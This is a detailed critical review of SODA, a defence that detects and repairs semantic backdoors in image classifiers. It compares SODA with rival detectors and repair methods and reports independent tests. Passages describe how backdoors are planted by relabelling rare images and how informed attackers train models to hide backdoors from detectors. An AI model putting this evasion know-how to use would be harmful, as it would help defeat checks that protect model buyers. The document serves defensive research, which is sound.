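Identifying the right pair of victim and target classes is much harder than detecting whether a backdoor exists. A ten-class network has 90 possible pairs, and a 101-class network has 10,100. Similarity between classes might help a detector guess that cars are the victims of a "truck" backdoor, but it is unlikely to help with unrelated classes like brains and Garfield. The Caltech101 and traffic-sign results are therefore especially good evidence that SODA detects something the attack introduced.

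The experiments tested too few networks to establish SODA's error rates precisely. A detector that wrongly flags 35 per cent of clean networks would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.65⁷) of passing seven in a row, so seven correct results cannot rule out a false-alarm rate that high at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. By the same calculation, 14 detections out of 14 are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 81 per cent.

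Both limits depend on the tested networks being a random sample of the ones a defender might meet, but one team trained them all, choosing the triggers by hand and using the same attack procedure. Tests on another group's networks, such as the tests Berta and colleagues later ran, are a better guide to how SODA performs elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether a rare class could cause a false alarm. A network that has seen few examples of a class might learn unusual weights for it, even without an attack. They trained four clean digit networks, each on 5,000 images of every digit except 5. The networks saw 5,000, 1,500, 500 and 50 images of that digit, respectively. SODA flagged none of the four.

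They conclude that class imbalance doesn't affect detection, but this experiment could only reveal false alarms, because none of the four networks had a backdoor. Adding these networks to the original seven lowers the upper limit on the false-alarm rate from 35 to 24 per cent, though five of the 11 clean networks are digit classifiers. There is some evidence about missed backdoors from the traffic-sign and Caltech101 collections, where classes naturally differ in size and SODA found all four backdoors. A harder test would make the victim or target class extremely rare.

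### How other detectors did

The table compares SODA with five other detectors. Ex-Ray outputs a probability rather than a verdict, so its row counts the networks to which it assigned a probability above 60 per cent.

| Detector | Attacked networks flagged, of 14 | Correct class pair | Clean networks flagged, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SubSample | 4 | 3 | 1 |
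| Neural Cleanse | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| K-Arm | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Ex-Ray | 9 | not given | 0 |

Sun and colleagues used two ways of estimating influence, leave-one-out and SubSample, in place of causal attribution. Leave-one-out measures how much a class score changes when a neuron is removed. SubSample averages that change over groups of neurons of a fixed size, because a neuron's effect may depend on which others are present.

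The two methods gave identical answers on all 21 networks, probably because removing a last-layer neuron changes a class score by the same amount no matter which other neurons are present. Averaging over groups then adds no information.

This comparison seems to change only the measure of contribution, so the difference between three correct pairs and 14 suggests that SODA's success depends on its offset, which makes silent neurons count.

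Neural Cleanse found none of the backdoors. It flagged one attacked CIFAR-10 network but identified the target as "cat" instead of "truck". It also identified "cat" as a target in both clean CIFAR-10 networks, so it was probably reacting to something in the ordinary data. This isn't surprising, since Wang and colleagues designed the method to detect a small symbol that causes the same answer on any image.

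K-Arm also reconstructs triggers, but it gives more computing time to the classes that look most promising. It flagged half of the attacked networks and three of the seven clean ones, so its flags are very weak evidence of a backdoor. It named the wrong pair of classes every time. In all three Caltech101 networks, including the clean one, it chose the same two classes. One was "face easy" and the other was presumably its near-duplicate "face", in which case K-Arm was detecting a natural similarity rather than a backdoor.

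### Ex-Ray's partial success

Ex-Ray came closest to SODA. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed it to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. In one of their examples, a small patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made a clean network classify 78 per cent of hummingbird pictures as juncos. A scanner that only looks for small, effective patches would wrongly report a backdoor in that network.

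Ex-Ray begins with a trigger that another scanner has reconstructed, then examines one hidden layer:

1. It finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the victim class from the target class. Swapping these neurons' values between images of the two classes must also swap the network's answers.
2. It finds the smallest set that does the same for victim-class images with and without the trigger.
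3. It compares the two sets. A large overlap means that the trigger uses the ordinary differences between the classes, so Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Otherwise, it treats the trigger as planted.

Liu and colleagues say that Ex-Ray is meant to remove false alarms from the results of another scanner, not to work as a defence on its own. One such scanner is ABS, which uses the behaviour of individual neurons to narrow its search for triggers. They tested Ex-Ray with ABS on 20 clean networks and five with the composite attack, in which two harmless objects together cause the fault. ABS alone flagged all 25. With Ex-Ray, it still caught all five attacked networks but flagged only four clean ones.

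In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, Ex-Ray separated all the attacked networks from the clean ones on three of the six image collections, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and clothing. It gave the eight attacked networks a 68 to 98 per cent probability of having been attacked, and the four clean ones 22 to 41 per cent. The two networks attacked with green cars got 98 and 94 per cent. This is surprising, because green also helps distinguish frogs from cars, so Ex-Ray might be expected to treat it as a natural trigger. Liu and colleagues describe a miss of this kind, where the planted trigger was a red polygon and a red border was one of the main differences between the two classes.

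It did much worse on the other three collections, where only one of the six attacked networks scored above 60 per cent. One attacked digit network scored 45 per cent, slightly less than the clean one. The attacked sign-language networks scored 11 and 23 per cent, against 9 per cent for the clean one, and the attacked Caltech101 networks scored 22 and 23 per cent, against 5 per cent. A defender who also had a clean network might notice these differences, but a defender using SODA has only the suspicious one.

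Ex-Ray did better than the summary by Sun and colleagues might suggest, since they emphasise the three collections where it failed. With a cutoff of 60 per cent, it would have detected nine of the 14 attacked networks with no false alarms. But Sun and colleagues didn't choose a cutoff in advance, and the score alone doesn't identify the class pair that SODA needs for its repair.

### Removal and its cost in accuracy

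The repair took between 14 and 255 seconds and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 14 networks. The removal table lists the digit networks, NN10 and NN11, three times by mistake. The accuracies before repair show that the second pair of rows belongs to the sign-language networks, NN13 and NN14, and the third pair to the Caltech101 networks, NN16 and NN17.

Accuracy fell in 13 of the networks. The traffic-sign networks lost 0.2 and 0.3 points, while the ResNet50 with the green-car backdoor lost the most, 4.9 points. In the remaining network, which classified a 2 on a black background as a 3, accuracy rose from 95.2 to 97.4 per cent. Three of the rival methods also improved that network, so the gain isn't specific to SODA.

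Sun and colleagues describe accuracy as "minimally affected", which is fair for traffic signs, but some of the other losses are substantial. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the repair added about 192 errors in the ResNet18 with the green-car backdoor and about 491 in the ResNet50. The repaired ResNet50 classified 82.2 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the ResNet50 that had never had a backdoor.

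A small drop in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in errors. The accuracy of the sign-language network that confused A with E fell from 99.88 to 95.74 per cent, so its error rate rose about 35-fold, from 0.12 to 4.26 per cent.

If the CIFAR-10 test set contains seven green cars, the ResNet18 repair corrected at most seven errors and added about 27 ordinary errors for each one corrected. The ResNet50 repair added about 70 for each. The repair can still be worthwhile, because an attacker can reliably exploit the green-car error, whereas nobody planned the new errors. But someone who isn't worried about an attack would be better off with the unrepaired network.

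The overall accuracy also doesn't show which classes the repair harmed, and Sun and colleagues do not report accuracy by class. The responsible neurons contribute to the target class, so accuracy may have fallen more on images of real frogs than on ships or aeroplanes. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of each class, so losing 491 correct answers would matter much more if most were in one class.

SODA repairs a network only after it detects a backdoor, so the clean networks lost no accuracy. Methods that skip detection don't have this advantage. The advantage depends on a low false-alarm rate, and seven clean networks are too few to show that SODA has one.

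### How many green cars?

Sun and colleagues do not say how many images with each trigger they used for testing, but their results suggest about seven green cars and six cars by striped walls. For the green-car networks, the changes in attack success rate under the rival methods include 0.1429, 0.2857, 0.7143 and 0.8571, which are one, two, five and six sevenths. For the striped-wall networks, the values are close to multiples of one sixth. Seven green cars is plausible, because CIFAR-10's test set should contain about six if they are as rare there as in the training images.

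The same reasoning gives approximate numbers for some of the other triggers. The last column of the table shows the highest true success rate compatible with zero successes, using a one-sided 95 per cent bound.

| Trigger | Likely number of test images | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Car by a striped wall | 6 | 39% |
| Green car | 7 | 35% |
| T-shirt with horizontal stripes | 18 | 15% |
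| Plaid shirt | 42 | 7% |
| 8 on a blue background | 59 | 5% |

These are the smallest numbers that fit the fractions, but multiples of them would fit too. With 14 green cars, for example, the limit would be 19 per cent.

The repair clearly had an effect. The attack worked on all seven green cars before the repair and on none afterwards, which is very unlikely to be chance. All 14 networks ended at zero, so it is also implausible that every repair left a third of its backdoor in place. But the tests were too small to establish whether a particular repair was complete. A repaired network that still classified one green car in ten as a frog would pass a test on seven cars almost half the time.

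Sun and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the average. Repeating the repair can show whether its result depends on random choices during training, but it doesn't increase the number of green cars in the test. They also don't report how much the three runs differed. When Abad and colleagues ran defences ten times against the same patch attack on CIFAR-100, accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them.

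An attack success rate of zero means only that the repaired network no longer classifies green cars as frogs. It might still classify some of them as trucks. The published results do not include the share of green cars that the network classifies as cars, so they don't show whether it makes such errors.

### How other removal methods did

Sun and colleagues compared SODA's repair with five other methods:

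- Randomized smoothing adds noise to an input many times and combines the network's answers.
- MOTH retrains the network to increase the distance between classes, so that turning an image of one class into another requires a larger change.
- NAD, as *3S-Attack* (2025) describes it, uses a second network as a teacher. It fine-tunes the suspicious network until its hidden layers focus on the same parts of an image as the teacher's.
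- ANP deletes the neurons that are most sensitive to disturbance.
- DFR retrains only the last layer, to make the network rely less on misleading correlations.

The table averages the published changes over all 14 attacked networks.

| Method | Change in attack success rate (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Networks with a final success rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | −97.2 | −2.0 | 14 |
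| NAD | −63.4 | −2.6 | 3 |
| ANP | −44.8 | −1.9 | 4 |
| DFR | −29.1 | −2.3 | 3 |
| Randomized smoothing | −5.6 | −1.7 | 0 |
| MOTH | −5.0 | −11.1 | 1 |

Randomized smoothing had little effect because it protects against small changes to an input, and the photographs of green cars that trigger the backdoor are unaltered. MOTH, which increases the distance between classes, removed only one backdoor, in a traffic-sign network, and that network lost 26 points of accuracy. Increasing the distance evidently doesn't help much when a network has already learned to group green cars with frogs.

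The other three methods worked well on some networks, and in three cases one of them did better than SODA. ANP removed the backdoor from the network that misread an 8 on a blue background and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 0.7 for SODA. DFR removed the striped T-shirt backdoor and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 for SODA. On the network that misread a 2 on a black background, NAD also reduced the attack success rate to zero, and it raised accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.2 for SODA.

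NAD removed both Caltech101 backdoors but lowered accuracy by 17 and 10 points, and it had no effect on the sign-language network that confused Z with L. ANP almost completely removed the sign-language backdoor but had no effect on either of the Caltech101 ones. A defender couldn't have known in advance which method to choose. SODA's main advantage in these experiments is that it worked every time.

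The count of networks below 5 per cent is stricter than Sun and colleagues' own. They credit ANP with removing six backdoors, but the attack still worked on 21 per cent of the trigger images in one of those networks, and apparently on one car in seven in another, the ResNet18 with the green-car backdoor.

Like SODA, DFR can change the weights from the last hidden layer to the class scores, but it had no effect on six networks, and in one traffic-sign network the attack success rate rose by ten points. DFR doesn't use SODA's reconstructed samples, so its failures fit the argument that clean images alone can't correct neurons that are inactive on them. The same problem may affect NAD, whose teacher is usually a copy of the suspicious network fine-tuned on clean data. If the fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor, the teacher can pass it on.

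A more direct test would be to run SODA's repair with and without the reconstructed samples, keeping everything else the same. Another would be to let the repair change all the weights, to see whether restricting it to the responsible neurons preserves accuracy. Sun and colleagues report neither experiment, so it is unclear how much each part of the repair contributes.

The comparison also depends on how well Sun and colleagues tuned the rival methods. ANP's result depends on how many neurons it deletes, and NAD's on how strongly the teacher guides the training. Abad and colleagues recommend tuning every method equally or using default settings for all of them, including the new one. They used default settings in their own experiments and acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they chose the rivals' settings. Better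 settings would be unlikely to make randomized smoothing competitive, since it isn't designed for natural triggers, but they might narrow SODA's lead over NAD, ANP and DFR.

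## Does detection hold up in independent tests and against an informed attacker?

Only one other team appears to have tested SODA on networks of its own. Berta and colleagues trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored image classifiers in the standard way, and SODA classified 15 of the 28 correctly, about as many as guessing would. On networks trained with a strong form of adversarial training, it classified 23 correctly. These results show that SODA's perfect score in Sun and colleagues' experiments doesn't carry over to everything researchers call a semantic backdoor. They don't refute that score, because Sun and colleagues built SODA to find a different kind of backdoor.

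### How the independent test worked

Berta and colleagues used ResNet-18 networks and CIFAR-10 images, a combination the original experiments also included. In each backdoored model, one class also contained a group of unrelated images from CIFAR-100, such as fruit and vegetables in the "horse" class. The backdoors worked on about 90 per cent of the images meant to trigger them, and the backdoored models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary images.

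They trained three sets of 28 models, one with standard training and two with adversarial training. Adversarial training slightly changes each training image in whatever way most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed image with its original label. This makes small disturbances less likely to fool the model. The weaker version could change each colour value by up to 4 of its 255 levels, and the stronger version by up to 8.

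The team ran the code that Sun and colleagues released, after adjusting how it rescales the images. Two of their choices favour SODA. They reported its best result across the settings recommended for this kind of network, and they recorded only whether it raised an alarm, so an alarm that named the wrong class still counted as correct.

The score they report is Youden's J:

J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

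The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean models that it passes. A detector that flags 12 of 14 backdoored models and passes 13 of 14 clean ones has a J of 0.79. One that flags every model has a J of 0, the same as guessing, because it passes no clean models. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the share of models a detector classifies correctly is (J + 1) / 2.

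| Models tested | SODA's J | Correct, of 28 | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class backdoored, standard training | 0.07 | 15 | 43% |
| One class backdoored, weaker adversarial training | 0.14 | 16 | 29% |
| One class backdoored, stronger adversarial training | 0.64 | 23 | 0.05% |
| All ten classes backdoored, standard training | 0.14 | 16 | 29% |
| All ten classes backdoored, stronger adversarial training | 0.21 | 17 | 17% |

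A detector needs at least 19 correct answers, or a J of 0.36, to do significantly better than guessing at the usual 5 per cent level. Only the score of 0.64 meets that threshold. Reporting the best of several settings slightly inflates that score, but even with ten settings to choose from, guessing would produce a score that high less than 1 per cent of the time.

Berta and colleagues don't explain why SODA improved so much with the stronger adversarial training. Both sets of adversarially trained networks were also trained on a million computer-generated images, so the extra data can't by itself explain the rise from 0.14 to 0.64. Perhaps a network trained this way can't rely on faint patterns and has to use separate neurons for the fruit, which would leave a clearer trace in the output weights. That is a guess, and it would be little help to someone buying a finished model, because the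 seller decides how to train it.

### Does the test refute the original result?

Chance doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, so SODA evidently works better on the networks in the original experiments than on the standard models in the new test. It was right about all 21 of the original networks, which would be unlikely if its true accuracy on them were below about 87 per cent. If its true accuracy on the standard models were 70 per cent, it would get 15 or fewer right less than 5 per cent of the time.

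The most obvious difference is the backdoor. Sun and colleagues relabelled a few images of one class, such as green cars, so their networks had to learn an exception to a rule they otherwise followed. Pictures of fruit don't conflict with any rule a network learns from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 also has only about 30 green cars for training, while a CIFAR-100 group has 2,500 images, enough to make the target class 50% larger.

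With so many examples, the earlier layers could learn to activate the ordinary horse neurons in response to pictures of fruit. The weights from those neurons to "horse" would then look much as they do in a clean model. SODA's measure in the last dense layer amounts to the size of those weights, so it would show nothing unusual. Nobody has checked whether this happened. The same thing could happen with green cars, but training on only 30 of them is less likely to reorganise the earlier layers.

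The lack of a victim class does not fully excuse SODA's missed detections, because SODA looks for a victim only after it detects an unusual target class. These models all had a target class, so SODA could have flagged them without finding a victim, and Berta and colleagues would have counted that as correct.

The training also differed. The standard models in the new test averaged 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the clean ResNet18 in the original study. SODA's recommended settings may suit less accurate networks better. If so, the problem would also affect green-car backdoors in well-trained networks. That would be a more serious weakness than failing on an unfamiliar kind of backdoor.

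J also doesn't show which models SODA got wrong, and that matters. A score of 15 out of 28 could mean that SODA passed all 14 clean models and caught one backdoor, or that it caught all 14 backdoors and passed one clean model. In the first case, the failure might be limited to this type of backdoor. In the second, SODA would be raising false alarms on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the type of backdoor would be irrelevant because clean models have none. The original experiments included only two clean CIFAR-10 networks, so they do little to rule out the second case.

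Berta and colleagues didn't test several of the original claims. They didn't run SODA's repair, score its choice of target class, or use any of the other five image collections. Most importantly, they didn't test SODA on relabelled images.

The missing replication would need an independent team to relabel images with a rare natural feature, train many networks on them, train clean networks in the same way, and run SODA on both groups with settings fixed in advance. The team would report missed backdoors and false alarms separately. To show that SODA's false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, they would have to test at least 59 clean networks and get no false alarms. Min and colleagues have already trained a CIFAR-10 network with the green-car backdoor, but they used it to test other defences.

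Other recent studies did not test SODA either. Abad and colleagues compared 16 defences, but SODA was not among them. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, Adithya, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no earlier defence against semantic attacks, although SODA had appeared the year before. Their triggers were sunglasses, tattoos and masks on photographs of celebrities, and they added the tattoos and masks with Snapchat filters. SODA's definition excludes triggers edited into a picture, so even a comparison on those images would have been another test of how far SODA generalises.

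### Backdoors in every class

To test SODA's weakness when several classes are abnormal, Berta and colleagues added a different group of unrelated images to each of the ten classes. The standard models still averaged 93 per cent accuracy, and the backdoors worked 86 per cent of the time, so these models performed almost as well with ten backdoors as with one.

The effect on SODA appears only with adversarially trained models. With the stronger adversarial training, SODA's correct answers fell from 23 to 17. With standard training, they rose from 15 to 16, but SODA was already performing at about chance level.

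Both tests used the same clean models. If SODA's settings were also the same, its results on those models didn't change, so all six additional errors were missed backdoors. In that case, SODA detected between 9 and 14 of the 14 models with one backdoor, but only between 3 and 8 of the models with ten.

This is a limit of the method, though it is outside the single-target problem that Sun and colleagues set out to solve. It is also unclear how easily it applies to relabelled images, because each class would need its own rare feature, with enough examples for the network to learn it. Nobody has published such a test of SODA.

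A detector can avoid the weakness by comparing the suspicious model with something outside it. Berta and colleagues' own method does this, and it perfectly separated the clean models from the models with ten backdoors, under both standard and adversarial training.

### Comparing a model with trained references

The method assumes an unusual setting in which a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer and orders a model from a company that trains neural networks. The authority supplies the images and knows the type of network and all the training settings, so it can train models itself and learn what an honestly trained model looks like.

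An honest result isn't a single set of weights. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images, and Berta and colleagues assume that the company can't reproduce a run exactly. The authority has to distinguish this normal variation from the effect of a backdoor, which it does as follows:

1. Train about 14 clean models and 14 models with various backdoors. These are the reference models.
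2. Choose a set of input images, such as the ordinary test images.
3. Run each image through the suspicious model and a clean reference model, and calculate how much their class scores differ.
4. Take the standard deviation of these differences over all the images. This is the distance between the two models.
5. Repeat this for every clean reference model and take the median distance as the suspicious model's score.
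6. Flag the model if its score is above a threshold. The authority chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored models, as measured by J.

The difference in step 3 is the cosine distance. For one image with class scores z₁ in one model and z₂ in the other, it is

1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

where z₁ · z₂ multiplies the matching scores and adds up the results, and ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. If both models give an image the scores 5, 2 and 0, the distance is 0. If the second model gives 2, 5 and 0 instead, the distance is 1 − 20/29, or 0.31. Doubling all the scores in one model changes nothing, so the measure compares the pattern of the scores and ignores their overall size.

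Ordinary test images can expose a backdoor that they don't trigger, because two models may both classify a photograph as a horse and still differ in the scores they give "deer" and "dog". Training a model to classify fruit as "horse" can shift those scores even when the top answer stays the same. Berta and colleagues tested many versions of the method and found that the standard deviation worked well overall. It has the advantage of growing when two models agree on most images but disagree strongly on a few.

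The table gives the results with ordinary test images and with whichever set of inputs worked best. The networks had standard training except where noted.

| Images and network | J with test images | J with the best inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, stronger adversarial training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
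| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), ResNet-18 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds), ResNet-18 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| VGGFace2 (faces of 100 people), ResNet-18 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A J of 0.86 means the method classified 26 of 28 models correctly, and most of these scores are far above SODA's. They are lower for dogs and faces, where the choice of inputs also matters more. On faces, the training images worked best, while images that the authority generated from the suspicious model gave a J of only 0.07. Picking the best inputs after seeing the results somewhat overstates the method's performance. An authority could choose inputs in advance by testing them on its own reference models, and it can also order a model for a task on which the method works well.

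The comparison with SODA is uneven because the reference method has the full training set, the recipe and 14 examples of backdoored models, while SODA has a single model and a small amount of clean data. The reference method also sets its threshold using models of the same type as those it tests, whereas SODA applies its usual rule for outliers. Ranking the 28 models by SODA's anomaly index and setting its threshold the way the reference method does would show whether SODA's measurements contain no useful information about these backdoors or only its threshold is wrong.

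Berta and colleagues estimate that getting the extra information takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. That is plausible, since the method needs 28 reference models and adversarial training takes several times as long as standard training. In the weaker version, the program makes three passes to alter each image before training on it, so one model takes roughly as much computation as four ordinary ones, and 28 take as much as 112. The authority only has to do this once for each task, as long as the task remains secret.

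Few buyers could use the method. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more common situation, much like the one SODA assumes, in which a developer has one model and a few clean images but can't train other versions. Its detector only needs to run the model, but it searches for triggers that alter the input: patches, blended patterns, filters and warping. It offers no obvious help against a backdoor triggered by an unaltered image, such as a photo of a green car. SODA suits this developer better, provided that the seller hands over the weights.

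The mystery shopping test also assesses the company, not the model a particular customer receives. A company that recognises the order as a test can train that model honestly and put backdoors in others. The method can't be used on a service that trains models on private data, because the authority couldn't build its references. It also detects any departure from the agreed recipe, so a company that stopped training early to save money could be flagged too. Berta and colleagues reasonably point out that customers would want to know about that as well.

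### Attackers who know the method

A detector that catches ordinary backdoors may fail against attackers who know how it works. Abad and colleagues found that about 58 per cent of the defence papers they reviewed considered an attacker who knows the defence. The share was higher at security conferences (67 per cent) than at AI conferences (55 per cent).

Sun and colleagues did test SODA against an informed attacker. They trained nine more networks on the handwritten digits, all with the backdoor that makes a network read an 8 on a blue background as a 3. This time, the attacker controlled the training and tried to hide the backdoor from SODA, emphasising hiding to a different degree in each network. SODA named the correct pair of classes in seven networks and missed the backdoor in the other two, whose accuracy had fallen to 21 and 11 per cent.

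Those two misses hardly matter in practice, because no buyer would accept a model with 11 per cent accuracy, which is close to guessing among ten digits. Both models had a 100 per cent attack success rate, but that may only mean that they output "3" for almost every input. Of the other seven models, one reached 77 per cent accuracy and the rest more than 98 per cent.

Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't evade SODA without seriously harming the model's accuracy, but their experiment supports this only for the strategy they tried. The seven successes involve the same digits, the same backdoor and the same type of network, so they are closer to one result repeated at different strengths than to seven separate results. The published figures also don't show whether the attempt to hide the backdoor changed what SODA measures. Six of the networks kept nearly all their accuracy, and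 a likely reason is that the attempt had little effect on them. If so, those six tests used an almost ordinary backdoor.

A more basic difficulty is that a claim of robustness covers every strategy an attacker might choose. A single successful strategy disproves it, however many others have failed. SODA's results on the models with ten backdoors already give a reason for doubt. It performed near guessing level even with the type of training that had previously let it find single backdoors, though the training data for these models contained added images rather than relabelled ones.

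Abad and colleagues likewise warn that testing a defence against an informed attacker isn't enough to show that it works. Even a defence that stops difficult attacks may fail against easy ones. One method they tested, which sorts the training data into compatible groups, left the simple patch attack BadNets succeeding 93.8 per cent of the time on CIFAR-100. They recommend testing each defence against simple, difficult and informed attacks, on several datasets and types of network.

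Berta and colleagues gave their own method a harder test than SODA's. They assumed that the company knew exactly how the authority would compare the models and trained its backdoored models to resemble clean ones. The models that hid their backdoors best also had weaker backdoors. The final test used 25 clean Imagenette models and 25 backdoored ones, 15 of which were made by an informed attacker. The best J was 0.68 with 28 reference models and 0.72 with 180. The higher score corresponds to 43 correct answers out of 50.

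SODA was not run on these models. K-Arm and Ex-Ray, the two rival detectors that needed no reference models, scored 0 and at most 0.08 respectively, which is no better than guessing.

The informed attacker also changed which inputs worked best. On similar Imagenette models without such an attacker, ordinary test images separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. In the mixed test, ordinary images reached a J of only 0.39 with 28 reference models and 0.48 with 180. The best results came from images that the authority generated from the suspicious model. The authority searched for images that the model confidently assigns to a class but that produce unusual activity in its last hidden layer. For the model that had learned to label fruit as "horse", the search produced fruit-like pictures, which a clean model scores very differently.

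If an authority had chosen the inputs that worked best against ordinary backdoors, it would therefore have used the test images and missed much of what the method could find. Berta and colleagues call their simulated attacker a best effort and say they can't rule out a better one.

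## What can editing a few neurons not repair?

Editing a few neurons can stop a network from labelling green cars as frogs, but only if the detector has found the right classes. Even then, the published tests do not show whether the repaired network recognises green cars as cars, whether the choice of neurons mattered, or whether the backdoor could return after further training.

### When detection picks the wrong classes

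SODA's whole repair rests on the detected classes. If detection goes wrong, the result depends on the error:

- If SODA finds no unusual class, it stops, and the backdoor stays in place.
- If SODA finds the right target but the wrong victim, it might alter photographs of trucks instead of cars. Trucks also have wheels, so the repair might help a little with green cars, but nothing in the procedure ensures this.
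- If SODA picks "cat" as the target instead of "frog", it also selects the wrong neurons. The repair then lowers cat scores and may leave the frog scores of green cars as high as before.

Sun and colleagues could not observe these outcomes, because detection found the right pair in all 14 attacked networks. Their attack success rate of zero applies only to correctly diagnosed networks. SODA detected backdoors about as well as guessing on the standard models that Berta and colleagues trained, so a defender could not have relied on it to guide a repair. Theoretical work shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who controls training can sometimes plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

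Other repairs have a similar weakness. Iwahana and colleagues estimate how the trigger changes the last hidden layer, but they have to identify the target class before they can use that estimate. They don't need a victim class.

A defender who doubts the detected pair could run SODA's repair on every pair. At 26 seconds each, the 90 pairs in a ten-class ResNet18 would take about 39 minutes, while the 10,100 pairs in a Caltech101 network would take more than 60 hours. But without trigger images, the defender couldn't tell which of the 90 repaired networks had lost the backdoor. If the defender instead applied all the repairs to one network, one after another, the losses in accuracy could add up.

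Running the detector again after the repair is a weak check. The repair changes the same weights that the detector measures, so a normal result might only mean that those weights no longer stand out.

### Do the reconstructed images contain the trigger?

SODA alters a photograph of a car until the network classifies it as a frog, and Sun and colleagues expect the changes to add green. The search could also produce an ordinary adversarial example, an image altered to change a model's answer. Such changes often look like faint noise to a person, and they work even on networks without a backdoor.

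In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) examine this ambiguity in networks with added triggers. They point out that a network may classify an altered image of a cat as "dog" because of the backdoor or because of ordinary dog features, and that its output doesn't show which. They searched for small changes to images that would make backdoored CIFAR-10 networks output the target class, and succeeded on 97 to 99 per cent of images for three kinds of backdoor and 22 per cent for a fourth. None of these images contained the original trigger.

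They then generated substitute triggers designed to use the backdoor and retrained the networks on correctly labelled images containing those triggers. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 95 per cent for three of the four kinds of backdoor. SODA may have the same weakness, because it also trains on substitutes for the real trigger.

The best reply is that Sun and colleagues tested their repair on real trigger images. After the repair, the network no longer classified the green cars in those images as frogs, whatever the reconstructed cars looked like. This is good evidence that the repair affected the planted backdoor, but it doesn't show that the reconstructed images contained green.

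The three-neuron network used earlier to compare reweighting with pruning shows why. Its wheel neuron has weights of 2 to "frog" and 3 to "car", its green neuron has a weight of 2 to "frog", and its eyes neuron has weights of 2 to "frog" and 3 to "bird". Suppose the search adds frog eyes instead of green paint to a car. The altered car scores 4 for "frog" and 3 for "car", so the network misclassifies it as a frog.

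Raising the wheel neuron's weight to "car" from 3 to 5 corrects this image. It also corrects a real green car, which now scores 5 for "car" and 4 for "frog", even though the repair never used a green image.

This repair is less reliable than one that changes the green neuron. If half of a green car's wheels are hidden and the wheel neuron's value falls to 0.5, the car scores 2.5 for "car" and 3 for "frog", so the backdoor still works. Raising the green neuron's weight to "car" from 0 to 2 instead would give this car 3.5 for "car" and 3 for "frog". A test with only a few green cars could easily miss the difference.

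A researcher with trigger images could check whether the hidden neurons that stand out on real green cars also stand out on the reconstructed ones. If they do, the search has probably recovered the trigger or something close to it. Sun and colleagues had already identified such neurons in their feasibility study, but they do not report this comparison.

### Would other neurons have worked as well?

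Sun and colleagues do not report trying the same repair on randomly chosen neurons or on the whole network, so the benefit of choosing neurons by their causal effect is unmeasured. The other methods they tested are poor substitutes for this control because they use different losses and training images.

Editing randomly chosen neurons could plausibly remove the backdoor. Suppose a green car's frog score is 1 point higher than its car score, and 20 random neurons each have a value of 1 on that image. Raising each neuron's weight to "car" by 0.03 and lowering its weight to "frog" by 0.03 raises the car score by 1.2 points relative to the frog score, which is enough to correct the label. But a real frog that activates the same neurons also loses 1.2 points of its lead over "car". Choosing neurons by their causal effect may therefore matter more for preserving accuracy than for removing the backdoor.

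An experiment to settle this would start each repair from the same backdoored network and use the same clean and reconstructed images, loss and number of training steps. The repairs would differ only in which weights they could change.

| Weights the repair can change | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Those of the responsible neurons | SODA as published |
| Those of equally many random neurons in the same layer, with many random draws | Whether the choice of neurons matters |
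| Those of equally many neurons chosen by leave-one-out | Whether causal attribution chooses better than a simpler measure |
| All weights in the last layer | Whether the repair needs a selection within the layer |
| All weights in the network | Whether restricting the repair preserves accuracy |

The researchers would have to tune the step size separately for each version, because a step that suits 20 neurons may be too large for a whole network. They would also need many independently trained networks and more trigger images. If attacks with 29 green-car images all failed, they could rule out a remaining success rate above 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

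If reweighting randomly chosen neurons removed the backdoor with the same loss of accuracy, the reconstructed images would explain the repair, and causal attribution would be useful only for detection. If retraining the whole network removed the backdoor but caused more errors on ordinary inputs, that would support SODA's restriction to a few neurons.

FT-SAM and the method of unlearning and relearning both worked on CIFAR-10 without selecting hidden neurons, so this step isn't always necessary for a repair.

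Iwahana and colleagues argue that methods that select neurons often choose badly, because defenders without trigger images can't measure how the trigger changes each neuron. SODA's feasibility study gives some reason to think SODA chooses better, but the study compared lists of neurons, not repairs.

### Neurons that the backdoor shares with normal behaviour

Cheng and colleagues, who developed UNIT, object that pruning can't separate the two functions of a hybrid neuron, which contributes to both correct answers and the backdoor.

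SODA's reweighting is gentler, but Cheng and colleagues argue that retraining without precise guidance also leaves hybrid neurons largely unchanged, because large changes to them would lower accuracy. SODA has more guidance than the methods they criticise, because its reconstructed images come with both the correct class and the class to avoid. How much this helps depends on how well those images represent the trigger.

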